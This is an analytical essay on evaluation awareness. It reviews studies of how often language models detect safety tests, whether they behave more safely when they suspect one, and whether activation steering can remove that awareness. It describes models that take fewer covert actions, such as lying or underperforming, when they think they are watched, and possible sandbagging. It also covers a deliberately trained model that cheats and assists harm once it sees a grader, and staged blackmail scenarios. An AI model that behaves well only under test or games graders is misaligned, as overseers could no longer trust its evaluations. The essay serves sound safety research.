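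The share of audits in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test is probably higher than 43%, because a transcript where the model suspected a test but the suspicion affected nothing would score 5 or less. The share in which suspicion changed the outcome could be lower. If the readouts show "test" and the model then refuses a request, a judge may reasonably connect the two, but the model might have refused anyway. Anthropic would have to rerun the scenario without the suspicion to find out. cheema mainly complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

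Figures from different measures can't be read as a trend. Anthropic reported signs in about 29% of transcripts that Mythos Preview privately considered it might be in a test. The forum overview gives 7.6% for the same model, but that is a share of turns, and a single suspicious turn is enough for a long transcript to count toward the 29%. Neither measure required the suspicion to influence a choice, so neither figure can be compared with the 43%.

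### Recent models

Even so, several measures suggest that awareness has increased. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in 10% to 15% of its behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the forum overview. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced suspicion significantly more often than prior models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the two models will behave in real use.

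Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, ran models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI through an Anthropic test that threatens a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that these Chinese companies' models went from almost no evaluation awareness to rates close to those of US models in a few months. The rate was 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

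Neo Research attributes the rise to a broader improvement in the models' abilities. That is plausible, but the scenarios come from a test that people have discussed widely online, so newer models may instead have been trained on more text about it. New, unpublished scenarios would help separate the two explanations. The scores also apply to one dramatic type of test, and a model that scores 60% there might rarely recognise a test made up of ordinary office work.

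Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to assess. Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. This judgement was about the tests and is not evidence that the model was misaligned. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, it rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal less once the model can recognise them.

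Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### How often the suspicion is wrong

Most of these figures concern the share of tests that a model recognises (a). The effect on real use depends just as much on the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests (b).

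Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is a test. Ten million conversations would then include 1,000 tests. The model would suspect 800 of these, along with 999,900 of the 9,999,000 real conversations, so only about one in 1,250 of its suspicions would be right.

This hypothetical model distinguishes tests from real conversations fairly well. It would score about 0.93 on the scale that Needham and colleagues used, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on agentic tasks. Its suspicions are still mostly wrong because tests are so rare. A cue would have to be about 10,000 times as common in tests as in real conversations to raise the probability of a test to 50%. A tidy prompt is not that distinctive, though the exact wording of a benchmark question might be.

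The model would therefore behave in a tenth of real conversations as it does when it suspects a test. Suppose it refuses 90% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it is as likely to suspect a test when a request is harmful as when it isn't, it would refuse 82% of harmful requests in tests and 54% in real use. The test would overstate the refusal rate by 28 percentage points. If the model detected tests almost perfectly, as Volkswagen's software did, the gap would be nearly 40 points. Mistaking real conversations for tests narrows the gap, but if suspicion made the model careless, real users would also get careless answers.

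The 10% rate is an assumption, and models seem to voice suspicion far less often in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. This category is broader than suspecting a test, so the rate of voiced suspicion should be lower. If one conversation in 10,000 was a test, and a model suspected 20% of tests and 0.01% of real conversations, about one in six of its suspicions would be correct. Unvoiced suspicion could be much more common, since most of the awareness Anthropic detected inside Mythos Preview during audits never appeared in its writing.

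An average over all real conversations can also hide the cases that matter most. Most people ask for help with code or an email, and these requests don't look staged. But when an employee has found evidence of a deadly cover-up, or a user reports that someone is planning an attack, the conversation has the same high stakes and improbable details that test designers invent. For these conversations b may be much closer to a, and a model that takes them for fiction could fail a person who is telling the truth.

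## Whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would with a real user, in which case its score is accurate. The error from recognition depends on the difference d1 − d0 in the formula for a partly recognised test. For an AI model, d1 and d0 can be the rates of any safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or heeding warnings, when the model does (d1) and does not (d0) suspect a test.

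A change in a model's behaviour when it recognises a test is harder to measure than how often it mentions tests. A model may refuse more of the requests it suspects are staged, but blatantly harmful requests are both easier to refuse and more like tests, so the suspicion may not be what causes the refusals. Researchers therefore either keep the request the same and vary what the model believes about the situation, or compare the model's decisions in a test with similar decisions in real use.

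Some experiments found that models behave more safely when they recognise a test, but another found hardly any change. When OpenAI compared a test with real coding work, its models did worse in the test.

### Better behaviour in tests

A model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or underperforming on purpose. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But after the training, the models also remarked more explicitly in their reasoning on being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added more. Some of the improvement may therefore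 disappear in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that, for this reason, safety benchmarks in general are too optimistic. They studied 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their results are more mixed than this argument suggests.

In one experiment, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, received 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as a real situation and as a hypothetical one. It firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. If hypothetical requests resemble tests, the model would look less safe in a test than in use, which is the opposite of what Nayan and colleagues argue. But compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which made up more than 70%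 of all responses to both versions.

It is also doubtful that the hypothetical wording made the model suspect a test. Its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 1.7% of the real versions and 3.9% of the hypothetical ones. It remarked that the situation was hypothetical much more often, in 12.0% and 23.3% respectively. The model may have refused less because nobody would get hurt in a hypothetical case, whether or not anyone was testing it.

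In a larger experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. They used the original wording and four altered versions of each request, and an AI judge decided whether each model had complied.

| Wording | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| States that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| States that the situation is real | 12.2% |
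| Each of the other two wordings | 18.1% |

Mentioning a grader lowered compliance by 4.8 percentage points, which fits the worry that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. But stating that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Comparing these two wordings gives the best contrast here between a test and real use, and the models were marginally less safe when the prompt mentioned a grader. Both sentences may simply have made the models more careful. The statement that a situation is real may also look staged, because real users seldom say this.

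The averages hide large differences between models. A hypothetical wording raised compliance by 30.1 points in one model, Qwen2-7B, while the wordings about graders and reality lowered it by up to 44.3 points in others. Of the 140 comparisons between an altered wording and the original, 21 were statistically significant. When Nayan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords instead of using the AI judge, only one comparison was significant. A developer who relies on keywords could therefore wrongly conclude that the wording doesn't affect a model's compliance.

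They also found that models that were better at telling test transcripts from real ones were less resistant to changes of wording (a correlation of −0.79). This is some evidence that models that are better at recognising tests are also more likely to act on that recognition. But training a model to follow instructions could produce both, since it improved detection in this study and presumably also makes a model more responsive to a sentence about graders.

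A model could also look safer by hiding what it can do. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when assessed for dangerous abilities. According to Kumari, the report says that people could instruct a model to do this, or that the model might do it on its own to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Anthropic observed models changing their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation, but it presents deliberate underperformance only as a possibility.

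### Remarks about tests that change little

The best evidence that recognising a test makes little difference to how models behave comes from a 2026 experiment on eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 500 prompts from each of four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, scenarios that give a model a reason to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

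The researchers ran each model ten times on every prompt. They sorted the runs by whether the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, then compared the most common answer in each group. Both groups had answered the same prompt, so a difference could not arise just because some requests were blatantly harmful. The share of answers in any category differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between the groups, mainly on the harmful requests. On the scenarios that tempted models to misbehave, the groups showed almost no difference for any model.

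The researchers also inserted remarks about testing into the models' reasoning. Remarks inserted a third of the way through had almost no effect on any of the benchmarks. Remarks at the start had a larger effect, and raised the share of noncommittal answers to political questions by 11.3 points. The researchers suggest that a model has often settled on its answer before it mentions a test. If so, a late remark about testing is weak evidence of why the model answered as it did.

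The small differences are less reassuring for the harmful requests than for the political ones. The researchers did not use jailbreaks, so the models seldom gave unsafe answers even when they suspected nothing, and suspicion could lower that rate only slightly. When the rate is so low, even a difference of 3.7 points can matter. If a model gave unsafe answers 5% of the time when it suspected nothing and 1.3% when it suspected a test, its real rate would be almost four times the rate measured in the test.

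Models may suspect a test without saying so, which could also hide an effect. Suppose suspicion raises the refusal rate by 10 points, but the model also suspects a test in half of the runs where it doesn't mention one. Comparing runs with and without a remark would then show a difference of only 5 points. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only suspicion that the models wrote down.

Averaging across models also hid some effects. When the researchers inserted a remark about testing, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b gave left-leaning answers to political questions 26.1 points more often, while the other models that changed became noncommittal. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests. The experiment is good evidence that most of these models answer single questions much the same way whether or not they mention a test. It is weaker evidence about agents, which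 make many decisions over a long task and so have more chances to act on a suspicion that they are being tested.

### Warnings in a test and in real coding work

OpenAI has compared how agents behave in tests and in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. For example, an agent cleaning up a folder might find a note warning that another team still needs the files.

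The "Respect Warnings" test measured how often six models responded properly. Hsu and Arnesen compared the results with de-identified records of real work with Codex. They matched the test with real decisions that depended on a similar distinction, so the paired choices were similar, but the tasks were not identical.

All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the agents wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

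Those last figures are far higher than the 0.01% of internal Codex conversations in which OpenAI had earlier confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight. The two measures differ, but the choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. Hsu and Arnesen studied moments when an agent encountered a warning, and a real warning may look like something a tester put there. Agents seem to mistake real cases for tests much more often in the situations that safety researchers care about.

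As Infobae reports, Hsu and Arnesen caution that the matching is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The matching is the more serious problem because test designers look for situations where models fail, so they may write warnings that are easy to overlook or that get in the way of the task. If warnings in real work are usually easier to follow, the models would do better there even if they never recognised a test.

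Chance is a less likely explanation. If each model were equally likely to do better in either setting, all six would do worse in the test only one time in 64. But any unfairness in the matching would push all six in the same direction, so the agreement between models isn't evidence against that. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its products behave better with customers than in tests. However, it didn't need this result to defend a poor score, since it published the study itself and treats the gap as a fault in its measurements.

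When a model also mistakes some real cases for tests, the error is (a − b)·(d1 − d0). In this study, a − b can be at most 83.7% − 4.6%, or about 79 percentage points. For suspicion alone to produce the largest gap, 37.4 points, it would have to lower the success rate by at least 47 points. If it did, telling an agent that it was being evaluated should greatly reduce its performance, at least in runs where it would not have suspected this anyway.

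Hsu and Arnesen told agents they were being tested and found no significant change in the success rate. This may be partly because most agents already suspected a test, so they learned nothing new from the announcement. If 80% of runs would have involved suspicion anyway, an announcement that lowered success by 47 points in the other 20% would lower the overall rate by only about 9 points, which a small experiment could miss. Still, the result is a reason to look for something more specific than suspicion.

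### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen looked at what the agents thought the test was measuring. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% in runs where the agent correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, 22.8% where it guessed the opposite objective, resisting prompt injection, and 46.1% overall.

The wrong guess could do harm. A warning in a file, like a prompt injection, is text that didn't come from the user. An agent that mistakes the warning for a planted instruction will carry on with the task because it is trying to behave safely.

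Splitting the results by the agent's guess about the test doesn't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because an agent that has already taken a warning seriously is more likely to conclude that the test is about warnings. To check, Hsu and Arnesen stated either the correct objective or an incorrect one in the prompt. The two shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

This is the strongest part of the study because the researchers chose what the agent read. But telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings is close to telling it to respect them. The experiment therefore shows that agents act on an objective stated in the prompt, and an objective they only guessed at might influence them less.

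A rough estimate from the published figures is that wrong or missing guesses could account for anything from just under half of the average gap to all of it. If every agent had guessed correctly, and the guess alone made the difference, overall success would have risen from 46.1% to 61.3%, or by about 15 points. The six gaps range from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so their average must lie between about 15 and 33 points. This assumes that each model counts equally in the overall rate. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often voiced a wrong objective, but with only six models, this is weak support for the explanation.

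The formula for a partly recognised test needs another term to allow for this. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model guesses the objective correctly and w the share in which it guesses wrongly. Let dr and dw be its success rates in those runs, and d0 its rate when it suspects nothing. Then

M − d0 = r·(dr − d0) + w·(dw − d0)

The two terms can cancel out. Suppose a model heeds 60% of warnings when it suspects nothing, 80% when it guesses correctly and 20% when it guesses wrongly. If it guesses correctly in 40% of runs and wrongly in 20%, the error is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. A researcher would find no difference between test and use, although the model changed its behaviour in most runs.

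If the next version of the model guessed correctly in 20% of runs and wrongly in 40%, the score would fall from 60% to 48%. The developer might think that the new version had become more reckless, even though it would treat real warnings just as the old one did.

People who notice a test usually know what it measures. A nurse who notices a hand hygiene auditor knows what the auditor is counting, so she cleans her hands more often. If she thought the auditor was timing how fast she worked, she might skip the dispenser. The audit could therefore make hospital staff look better or worse than they are, depending on what they think is being measured.

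### Ability and safety

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how a model's guesses about the purpose of a test vary when the test measures refusals. They took 55 prompts from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each. An AI grader then sorted the runs by any guesses in the model's reasoning about what the user was testing. Some runs included a guess that the user was testing the model's abilities, such as following complicated instructions, and others a guess that the user was testing its safety, meaning whether it would refuse.

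| What the model thought the user was testing | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused almost twice as often when it thought the test was about safety as when it thought the test was about ability. Some prompts may both suggest a safety test and be easier to refuse, so Zhuang and Aranguri also compared runs of the same prompt. In that comparison, the model complied on average 57.3% of the time when it suspected a test of ability and 25.2% when it suspected a test of safety. The gap is 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 42).

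This supports the idea that the guessed objective matters, but not the simplest version of that idea, in which a model that suspects a test of ability complies to show what it can do. Such a model should refuse less often than one that suspects nothing, but Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often. It also refused 77.2% of the time when it mentioned a test without naming a purpose, nearly as often as when it suspected a test of safety. Every kind of suspicion went with more refusals on these prompts, so a test that provoked suspicion would probably make the model look safer than it is.

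Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 prompts because they provoked the most remarks about testing, so the figures don't describe harmful requests in general. They also inserted sentences about ability or safety into the model's reasoning to see how compliance changed. The paper's results section reports that sentences about ability lowered compliance and sentences about safety raised it, but its discussion section reports the opposite. Until they resolve this contradiction, the evidence that the model's guess about being tested causes its behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

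Zhuang and Aranguri's result can be reconciled with the eight-model experiment, which found little change. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the change on harmful requests in that experiment, and it is the main model they tested. The prompts also differed. Models almost always refuse a plain harmful request, but they refuse jailbreak-style requests less consistently, so a suspicion of being tested is more likely to change the response. The difference in prompts may also explain the results for Kimi K2.5. It hardly changed its answers to harmful requests in the eight-model experiment, but Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier work in which a sentence about being in a test did change its compliance.

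An unusual model built by Anthropic behaved much worse when it suspected a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic trained this version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks it could find. Many such tasks are faulty or impossible, so a model learns to cheat to get a good grade. Hacker Opus cheated readily on graded tasks but refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to help by adding a prompt saying that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

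When this model recognised a grader, it did whatever would score well. Anthropic deliberately gave it this fault, so the example isn't evidence that commercial models help terrorists when they see a grader. It does show that training can make a model respond to grading in the opposite way from a nurse who sees an auditor.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test therefore explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In a test of refusals, a model that suspects it is being tested can usually tell what the tester hopes to see, so suspicion tends to make it look safer. In OpenAI's test of warnings, the agents often misread the purpose and did worse. Questions about politics or moral dilemmas have no obviously correct answer, so a suspicious model has less reason to change what it says.

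This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it across all of these settings. The differences could also come from the models, the prompts or the way researchers detected suspicion. A useful experiment would give the same models several kinds of test, randomly vary the stated objective between runs of each test, and compare the results with matched cases from real use.

### Comparing models and reporting the effect

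A test that gets the rate wrong can still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which scored better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI concludes that the test still gave useful information for comparing them.

That conclusion is reasonable for large differences between models, but less so for small ones, because the gap was not the same for every model. Suppose one model heeds 90% of warnings in real use and has a gap of 35 points, while another heeds 75% and has a gap of 12. The first would score 55% in the test and the second 63%, so the test would rank the worse model higher. Both gaps are within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found. OpenAI also gives no figure for how closely the two rankings agreed. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5%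 level.

To correct a test score, a developer needs to know the direction of the effect as well as its size. cheema found this information missing from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The 43% of transcripts that Anthropic flagged could include some where the model became more careful, some where it became less careful, and some where it misunderstood the test.

*igor ivanov's shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which the company suppressed one internal representation of testing and saw "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". With it suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This partly answers cheema's complaint, because it gives the effect's direction and rough size. But it compares two versions of a staged audit, and a real user's conversation may differ from both.

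OpenAI has started to track the gap between its agent safety tests and real use, which is closer to what cheema asked for. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it will have to measure the gap again for each new model, because a correction for a 10-point gap would be far too small for a 37-point one. OpenAI also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next, so even the gap for a model's immediate predecessor could be a poor guide.

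## Experiments that remove a model's awareness of the test

OpenAI could compare its tests with real use because people were already using its models. A developer has no records of real use for a model it hasn't released, and a capable model may recognise any test the developer builds. Some researchers therefore alter the model's internal activity so that it no longer represents the situation as a test, then repeat the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

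If the alteration removed all suspicion and had no other effect, the new score would be d0, the model's rate of safe behaviour when it suspects nothing. The main difficulty is showing that the alteration had no other effect.

### How steering works

The usual method is activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a recipe from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and others. The recipe starts with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one includes wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

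A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. The researchers pick a layer and record its activations at the last token of every prompt. If rᵢ stands for the activations on the real-looking prompt in pair i, and tᵢ for those on the test-like prompt, the direction is the average difference:

v = [(r₁ − t₁) + … + (r₁₆ − t₁₆)] / 16

Because the prompts in a pair are otherwise alike, this should cancel most of what has nothing to do with testing. While the model answers a new prompt, the researchers change its activations h at that layer to

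h′ = h + α·m·v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, m is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "real user" and a negative α towards "evaluator". At a strength of 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

The researchers then compare the steered model's behaviour with the unsteered model's. They should also try adding a vector of the same length in a random direction, to see how much behaviour changes just because the model was disturbed.

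Heidari and colleagues steered four models on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and graded each answer from 0 to 3 on how openly it showed awareness of a test. Steering towards "evaluator" raised the average grade by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Olmo3-7B, but only 0.2 in the larger Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and returned empty answers at many settings. This is good evidence that steering in this direction can affect what some models write about tests, but the grades did not measure safety.

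### Opposite effects in different models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) measured harmful behaviour directly in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They trained a probe on passages where a model's reasoning mentioned being tested. They then edited the model's weights, rather than adjusting its activations as it ran, by adding the probe's direction to the 800 rows most closely aligned with it or subtracting it from them.

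They then gave three models 150 harmful tasks, each in two versions. One version might ask for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other for a forged transcript from "Test University". A model counted as complying if it called the tool that would produce the document.

| Model and version of the task | Unedited | Less awareness | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real name | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
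| QwQ-32B, invented name | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, real name | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented name | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real name | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented name | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Reducing awareness lowered compliance in QwQ and Distill-Qwen but roughly doubled it in Qwen3. If the edited models behave as the originals do when they don't suspect a test, awareness makes Qwen3 look safer than it is and the other two look less safe than they are.

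Qwen3's compliance rose both with the edit meant to reduce its awareness of the test and with the edit meant to increase it. If the edits had changed only the model's suspicion, they should have had opposite effects. They may have damaged its ability to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem used strengths of up to 0.35 to reduce awareness and only up to 0.07 to increase it. Their main results can't rule out such damage, because they compare the edited models with unedited ones, not with models given a random edit of the same size.

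Alternatively, the edit may have reduced Qwen3's suspicion that it was being tested much more than its suspicion that the scenario was hypothetical. On a separate set of prompts, the edit cut Qwen3's remarks about being tested from 22.9% to 6.2%, but its remarks that the scenario was hypothetical fell only from 31.0% to 23.1%. In QwQ, the same edit cut remarks about hypothetical scenarios from 32.0% to 7.3%. A model may be especially willing to forge a transcript if it still thinks the scenario is made up but no longer suspects a test. This is speculative, though it fits Zhuang and Aranguri's finding that Qwen3-32B refused much more often when it suspected a safety test.

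The effect may also be specific to tool calls. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change on HarmBench or on the prompts used to build the probe. In both cases, an AI judge decided whether the model had complied, and they suggest that it may have missed partial compliance.

### Steering Claude

Anthropic has run steering experiments on its own models, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, covers two kinds of directions in a model's activations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some came from contrasting sentences that introduced a scenario as real with ones that introduced it as fiction. Others were features, which are directions that an automated method finds and that researchers label by the text that activates them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing features related to testing made Sonnet 4.5 mention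 tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more.

Sonnet 4.5's good test scores therefore seem to depend partly on recognising the tests. But with that recognition suppressed, it still typically behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and at worst about as well. Anthropic points out that the effect doesn't require deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In a separate analysis, the features explained only a small part of why the model misbehaved in some runs and not others.

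In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, steering reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on misbehaviour, according to Hua. Anthropic had stopped training on staged temptations like those in its tests, and Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave. The steering may also have left much of the model's awareness of the test intact, since Anthropic steered only at the middle layer and the remarks did not disappear.

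Anthropic saw a moderate increase in misbehaviour when it suppressed one representation of testing in Claude Opus 4.6. The other directions it tried, and its random controls, had substantially smaller effects, according to the passage Ivanov quotes. The comparison with random controls is useful, but the largest of several effects is likely to be partly due to luck, so Anthropic should have repeated the test with that direction on new scenarios.

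In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". The results for these four models don't establish a trend, because both the models and the experiments changed.

### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would behave in these scenarios if it didn't suspect a test, so researchers can't check whether steering recovered that behaviour. Hua and others avoided this problem by training models to behave one way in tests and another in deployment, then steering them on prompts that would normally trigger the test behaviour. They report that steering switched the models to their deployment behaviour and could also switch them the other way.

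This is the best evidence that steering can recover what a model does outside a test, because the researchers already knew what that behavior was. But they had trained the models to behave differently in tests. A difference that arises by accident in ordinary training may depend on several related ideas, such as whether a situation is fictional or who will grade the answer, and one steering direction might not capture them all. A developer testing a new model also doesn't know how it behaves outside tests, so they can't check whether the steering is strong enough.

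### Editing the written reasoning

In their September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the models' written reasoning instead of their activations. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about tests, and less often when they added such remarks. General damage from the edits is an unlikely explanation, since it would tend to shift behaviour in the same direction in both cases.

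When researchers edit a model's written reasoning, they can read exactly what they changed, which they can't do when they edit a direction in its activations. But deleting a remark about being tested leaves in place whatever led the model to write it. Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a remark and let the model continue. It voiced the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of the continuations, and in 53% of those it did so in the first new sentence. Since a sentence of this kind did change Kimi K2.5's compliance, this kind of edit may work in one model and fail in another.

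### A book on a shelf

In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's steering approach on GLM-5, a large open-weight model. The team used the staged blackmail scenario and steered at all layers. It also tested the steered model on maths and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering hadn't ruined its general abilities.

Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that steering GLM-5 with a direction meant to suppress its awareness of being tested changed how often it resorted to blackmail. A control direction, made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate about as much. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being tested.

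Smith's article is labelled as AI-generated, so its details may be wrong, but Zhuang and Aranguri cite the same replication for the main finding that steering with unrelated directions can match the effect of directions designed to suppress awareness. The replication therefore supports Anthropic's observation that steering can change misbehaviour, but not the explanation that it works by removing awareness. Smith reports that the replication team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal models gaming their tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on those experiments.

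The result also shows why a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of n dimensions, the overlap between two random directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is typically about 1/√n. With 5,000 dimensions that is about 0.014, so steering along a random direction hardly affects any particular concept. The difference between a model's activations on two English sentences lies among directions the model uses, and it can overlap much more with concepts that affect behaviour.

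A better control is a large set of directions made from unrelated sentence pairs and scaled to the same length. If the test direction is no different from 19 such controls, it has only a one in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

### Neighbouring concepts

A direction can pass that check and still act through a concept closely related to testing. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing each direction with one for a rival concept. They made one direction for judging acts by rules and another for judging them by their effect on welfare. Prompting a model to use one framework raised its score on that framework and lowered its score on the other. But steering with either direction changed both scores similarly, because both directions consisted mostly of the same general request to apply some ethical framework.

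A similar check would compare the direction for test awareness with directions for fiction and caution. If the fiction direction changes how often the model blackmails just as much, the experiment hasn't shown that test awareness caused the change. This is a particular concern for Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic made some of the test-awareness directions from sentences about fiction.

The direction may also combine ideas with opposite effects. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction that contrasts an automated grader with a human one. A commenter on the post split this direction into a part for who grades the answer and a part for the grading criterion. The unsteered model scored 19 for power-seeking. Steering with the first part raised the score to 42, steering with the second lowered it to 13, and steering with a random direction gave 24. The commenter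 describes the work as rushed, but the method could help researchers separate awareness of a test from other ideas.

Steering can also change a model's guess about what a test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness of being tested. Among the runs that mentioned a test, the share in which the model guessed that the user was testing only its safety fell from 44% to 19%, and the share in which it guessed only ability rose from 29% to 57%. The model complies more when it suspects a test of ability, so a change in compliance could come from this shift in its guesses rather than from a change in how strongly it suspects a test. Smith reports that, in GLM-5, steering directions aimed at the purpose of a test may work at least as well as ones that suppress awareness altogether.

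### When behaviour doesn't change

If steering has no effect on behaviour, awareness may not matter, or the steering may have failed to remove it. The earlier hypothetical model suspected a test in 80% of test runs and refused 82% of harmful requests across all runs, but it refused only 50% when it suspected nothing. Steering that removed all suspicion would lower its score from 82% to 50%, but steering that removed suspicion from only half of the suspicious runs would lower it to 66%. A developer who assumed that the second kind of steering had removed all suspicion would underestimate the effect of awareness by half.

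In a comment, Hua suggests steering at several layers until the model no longer mentions tests. Someone replied that this might only stop the model from mentioning its suspicion, while the suspicion still affects its behaviour. Researchers therefore need a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on what the model writes. For a blackmail test, Anthropic estimated awareness that the model didn't voice from its activations, according to the system card passage that Ivanov quotes.

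Such measures matter especially for open-weight models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never voiced awareness of being tested when given staged temptations, so counting such remarks would not show whether steering had worked. A direction that detects a test also may not control how the model responds to it. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that separated test wording from deployment wording fairly well but, according to its title, did not detect deliberate underperformance. A developer could try the same steering on a model like Hua's, where the correct result is known, before treating unchanged behavior as reassuring.

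Steering that is too strong can also hide misbehaviour. The model may return an empty answer, and counting that run as safe would overstate the model's safety. Heidari and colleagues excluded empty answers from their averages, but this can bias the result too if the steered model returns them mostly on the hardest prompts. Researchers should report how many answers they dropped at each steering strength, along with the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

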